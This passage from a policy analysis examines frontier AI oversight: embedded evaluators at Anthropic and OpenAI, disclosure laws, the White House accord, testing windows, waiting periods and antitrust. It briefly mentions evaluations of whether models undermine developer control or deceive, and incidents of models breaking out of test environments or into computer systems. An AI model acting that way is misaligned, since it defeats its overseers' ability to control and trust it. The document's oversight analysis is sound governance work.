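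The August report shows what private access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the one METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

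The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to a doubling of the rate of progress, which is a warning sign under Anthropic's policy. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but disagreed about how near the models were to the threshold.

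Google's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework report it wrote on Gemini 3 Pro, which defines dangerous levels of ability and explains why the model had not reached them. METR, an outside evaluator, covered Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR looked at whether AI agents could cause harm inside a company, whether they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could include in the public report. METR said it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

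That study covered four competitors at once, so none of them had to reveal more than its rivals to take part. But it was a four-week pilot, and Google has not published any commitment to repeat it.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that evaluators need the same access as employees, since testing only the finished model would have come too late. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a lab monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can test just by questioning the model.

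Under Amodei's September commitment, embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions.

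*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto those conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require METR to remove sensitive findings. Both are right. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speedup in its first large report from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

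METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

Anthropic says the redacted details could speed up other developers. If so, it can't show them to the public without also showing them to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence and act on it while keeping it confidential.

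Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew one of the planned checks before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This was probably the check most relevant to a race between labs. A lab that delays a model for safety may use the freed chips for safety research or for more capability research, and outsiders can't tell which without figures on how it divides its computing power. The public knows about the withdrawal because METR disclosed it.

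Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a further test of its monitoring.
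- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

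One rule limits when Apollo, an outside evaluator, can publish what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

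These rules reasonably protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but they also make it harder to report problems that only staff know about. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits publicly essential to the agreement. This right matters because readers might otherwise mistake a gap in the evidence for a clean result.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

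Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

The last objection is the strongest. A bank can't refuse its supervisor entry or pick a more agreeable one, and the supervisor can order it to change its practices. METR is inside Anthropic by invitation, and when Anthropic withdrew the check on computing power, METR could only report that it had done so. But METR is more useful to the public in one respect, because it publishes its conclusions even when the company might not like them, while bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential.

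Gyges' worry about closeness rests partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic's minimum rules for reviewers of its risk reports cover money and personal relationships but don't mention job offers. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include cooling-off periods as well as disclosure of conflicts.

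METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants. It called the evidence in one report inadequate, told readers that the wording of another understated the speedup, and revealed the cancelled check. But readers can't tell from what METR published whether it softened or dropped other criticisms to protect its access, the danger Chan described.

A more practical problem is that the outside teams are small. METR's team at Anthropic put in roughly half a person-year, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Apollo's six people at OpenAI would put in about two person-years if they all worked there full time. Money may not be what limits METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few people understand frontier training well enough to notice what a lab has left out, and the labs want to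 hire them too.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of its models, but Anthropic will pay its other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, to embed evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

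Payment alone doesn't make an evaluation worthless, since companies pay their own financial auditors. But those auditors work to established standards and can face legal penalties for a careless audit. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust the technology.

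Whoever pays them, evaluators can slow a hurried launch only if the lab has to consider their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. When Apollo decided that it couldn't formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 in the time it had, Anthropic disclosed this and launched the model anyway. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed, and they receive outside comments only if any are available by then.

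## Rules for when and how models are released

Evaluators can't make a lab wait for them to finish testing, but a rule can. Most of the rules in force in late 2026 only require labs to publish or report something. Stronger proposals would protect the weeks of testing before a launch, or slow the research that leads to the next model. A lab can adopt some of these rules alone, but adopting others would let a rival overtake it unless every lab followed them.

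### What labs must publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they meet those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice and reporting to the EU's AI Office.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
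|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where publishing them helps to reduce risk |
| Sent to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months | A full model report |
| When | Before or at launch | By the EU launch, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report first |
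| What developers may leave out | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety | From the public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. New York's main addition is a shorter deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, 72 hours instead of the 15 days California normally allows.

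These laws address rushed releases that depend on going unnoticed. A lab that launches a model before finishing its tests has to describe its risk assessment on launch day, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small penalty for a large developer, which the act defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million, since each fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue.

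Neither state forbids a rushed release. Under both laws, a lab can honestly report that it did little testing and still release the model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but not how many days those evaluators had. Labs could add the dates with almost no effort and without revealing anything to rivals about how to build a model.

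Several labs published risk summaries voluntarily for years before SB 53 required them. The law matters most for a lab that would otherwise stop publishing them. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all launched models without a system card, and by late 2026 every major lab was publishing them. SB 53 may have helped, but the labs had also faced public criticism and new EU rules, so nobody knows how much of the change it caused.

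Congress could replace the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

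### How often regulation has delayed a launch

If a government regulates models, companies may launch them late in its market, or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines how often this has happened across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared access in Europe with access in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

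Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, 68 cases in all. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

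Few of these delays involved the strongest model at the time. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use the model as soon as Americans could. Delays also became rarer, and none affected publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

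GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any launch. This is an early result, because the act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026.

The study is better evidence of how regulation affects European users' access to models than of how it affects the race between labs. When a company skipped Europe, it still launched in the United States, so its rivals saw the model on the same day and its research continued. Because GovAI measures European delays against American launch dates, it would count no delay if a rule made a company launch four weeks later everywhere.

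### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
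- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also requires companies to stop their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents.

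The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company must now form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty if it doesn't, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls.

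The accord addresses unfinished or faulty safeguards, including those on models that a company uses only internally. It doesn't address the pressure to launch first, because none of the four layers requires a company to wait for the auditor before launching a model. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

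Gan used a model of three racing labs and found that the accord would not slow them, because each would gain as much as before from speeding up. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall to about 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on research speed.

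In this model, safer technology makes racing less dangerous for labs, so they race harder and lose part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, for example, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace. But labs would raise the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

These figures depend on the same invented scenario as Gan's other results. The accord doesn't require a particular level of safety spending. The model doesn't represent an audit, so it can't show whether the auditors will find anything. An audit can expose weak controls even if only one company commissions it. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. Without published results, rivals can't use the audits to confirm that a competitor has kept its promises.

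### A guaranteed evaluation window

A minimum testing period would deal directly with launches that leave evaluators too little time. Regulators could start with the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice already calls appropriate for most evaluations. Most of the known testing periods were less than half as long.

The American arrangements don't guarantee a minimum testing period. In May 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with AI companies under which it would "conduct pre-deployment evaluations", according to CGTN (2026). A voluntary White House framework from the summer provides for testing up to 30 days before public release, so three days would also satisfy it. Amodei's proposed legislation would make testing mandatory and have government agencies, or organisations they license, carry it out (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to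 Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A legal minimum for evaluators' access time would need to define what counts as access. METR had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks, but only about two days to collect its main results on the final version. A useful rule would begin the required period when evaluators receive the version the lab means to release, and restart it after any substantial change. It would also guarantee evaluators enough computing power to use the time fully.

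One lab could adopt such a window alone at a moderate cost. If it launches every model four weeks later, it loses four weeks of sales on each model, but the time between its launches stays the same. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have lost its competitive position when the government held back their models in the summer of 2026, but both labs were held back, so a lab acting alone might lose more.

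A longer window does nothing to slow research, though, if staff use the model to build the next one in the meantime.

### Confidential warnings

Governments could also require labs to report dangerous abilities privately, to officials and to the people who can fix the weaknesses those abilities could exploit. This addresses a different cause of haste, which is that rivals learn from a public warning how far a lab has progressed. A lab can report privately even if other labs don't, because rivals who don't see the report can't react to it.

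Ding's model is the main argument for a private disclosure channel, and Anthropic's private reports about software flaws are the best practical example. But Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview publicly, so we can't tell from this example whether rivals reacted less strongly because the reports were private.

The summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires already work this way, but the public can't tell whether officials do anything with them.

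Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. They can do this and still give some warnings privately. It makes sense to publish a report that a model broke out of a test environment, because it mainly shows that the lab's controls failed. But a report that a model can design a working cyberattack shows what is possible, which may make a rival hurry, so it makes more sense to send that privately to people who can act on it.

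### Waiting periods before internal use

Disclosure laws and testing windows do not stop a lab from using a new model in its own research as soon as the model works. A waiting period would prevent the lab from using the model to build more capable ones until a fixed time had passed.

In November 2026 Anthropic CEO Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human understanding or control. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Amodei also said Anthropic would try a 14-day period itself, which could grow over time. According to Lotz, the 14-day period would apply to each model that "advances the frontier".

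Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

The AI Futures Project modelled three of these measures. Lifland gives the median delay in reaching two milestones: full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work.

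| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland reports only that Anthropic's six-week training delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

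A six-week delay thus seems to achieve far less than a two-week wait. One reason is that the 14-day figure assumes the rule applies repeatedly throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, whereas Anthropic delayed one training run. Another is that a waiting period restricts the research itself, while Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the models they already had.

Repeated waits before staff can use new models add up. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research once it is available to them, and the first one takes eight months to build. With no wait, each later model takes half as long as the one before. With a two-month wait, researchers must keep using the older model for two months each time.

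| | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Second model | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third model | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth model | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

Research continues during the wait at half its possible speed, so the second model arrives only one month late. The delay then grows with every model. The AI Futures Project's figures also show a longer delay to the later milestone.

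The same reasoning explains why holding up a single model costs so little. If that model would make research m times as fast, and other work continues during a delay of D days, then:

time lost = D × (1 − 1/m)

A 42-day delay to a model that doubled the speed of research would set the lab back 21 days. A loss of 2 to 3 days would mean the model makes research only 5% to 8% faster. The AI Futures Project's own model of the delay is much more elaborate, but a small loss is plausible if Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

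Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he and Lifland are measuring different things. Starting a training run six weeks late could put Anthropic six weeks behind in the market and lose it customers, while barely changing the date when AI becomes dangerous. The figure of 2 to 3 days also covers only the training delay. Moving researchers to safety work might slow Anthropic's progress more, because it takes people off capabilities research.

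All of these estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland describes them as medians of wide distributions. The underlying forecasts vary even more. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the time from automated coding to AI that beats human scientists in every field run from 9 to 18 months, while forecasts at the slow end of the range run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The relative size of a two-month delay therefore ranges from large, if that period lasts nine months, to trivial, if it lasts ten years.

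The estimate for a 60 to 90-day period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. A lab could therefore make many small improvements, each below the threshold, and use each one immediately. To prevent this, the rule would need to measure progress from the last model that had completed the waiting period.

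Anthropic could probably keep up a 14-day wait alone without losing its place, since the modelled delay is two to four weeks and the leading American labs are usually a few months apart. A 60 to 90-day wait could use up a lead of that size, so it would need to bind every American lab. It would also use up part of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that lead, but with little room to spare if the lead is only 6 months.

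Someone would have to check which models a lab's researchers were using. An embedded evaluator could do this from the lab's records, but outsiders couldn't. The wait also gives evaluators time with a model before the lab starts using it internally. Fourteen days contain ten weekdays, half the number the EU's code recommends, while 60 days contain about 43.

### Limits on capability or computing power

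OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on limits on how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would slow research more directly than a waiting period if the safeguards took a long time to build. It would do little if only one lab followed it, because rivals could go past the limit and take the lead. The labs would also have to agree on a measure of capability, and Kaplan has shown how a lab could get round one based on pretraining loss.

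Lifland doubts the approach of blocking a model until its developer shows it is safe enough. Nobody can yet reliably measure the risk from an advanced model, so every decision would involve a disputed judgement. He still thinks governments should be able to block releases and internal use, because companies can't be trusted to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that labs may spend on AI research, which resembles the common rule in Gan's model. An inspector could check compliance with the cap without deciding whether any particular model was dangerous, but would need to see how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic withdrew METR's planned check of this allocation.

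Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks that learning to control superintelligent AI will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right, every domestic rule described here would provide far too little time, but a waiting period of a few months would help a lot if researchers need only an extra year or so.

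### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to delay product releases may be breaking the law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or divide a market, and an agreement to pause development can look like both. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from working together, even if their fear of one is unfounded.

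The legal risk depends on how the labs want to cooperate. Felstead lists several forms of cooperation, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, setting common standards, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so the law evidently doesn't prevent all of these. A joint pause is the hardest to defend because customers lose something, at least temporarily.

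Until 2024, joint guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. That year Anthropic asked regulators what kinds of safety cooperation the law allowed. Felstead suggests new guidance, or a law modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing.

Gan notes that even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly and set standards. American authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying standard-setting and joint research against the harm to competition. The companies could therefore defend meetings about safety controls more easily than meetings about launch dates.

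Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect their own position.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to private agreements among labs to slow down, but a much smaller one to legislation, because a company that obeys a legal waiting period hasn't made an agreement with its competitors. This is one reason for labs that want a slowdown to ask Congress for a law that sets the pace instead of an antitrust exemption.

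### Do the rules protect the biggest labs?

Critics outside the government make a similar accusation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights reduce their commercial advantage. A rule that made such models harder to sell would help the companies calling for it.

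The accusation that release rules protect leading labs fits some rules much better than others. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so it spares most start-ups. A waiting period before internal use would slow the leading lab most. Anthropic, for example, would have to leave its best model out of its research for weeks while a lab further behind caught up.

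A limit that slows every lab's research equally suits the leaders better than smaller companies, which lose the chance to overtake them by moving faster. Mandatory audits by licensed organisations also cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue, unless the law exempts it or the government pays.

The broad antitrust exemption deserves the most suspicion because labs could use it to delay price competition as well as dangerous research, and outsiders would have trouble telling which they were doing. An exemption would be harder to misuse this way if it covered only safety testing and research speed, required a regulator to be present, and barred discussion of prices or customers.
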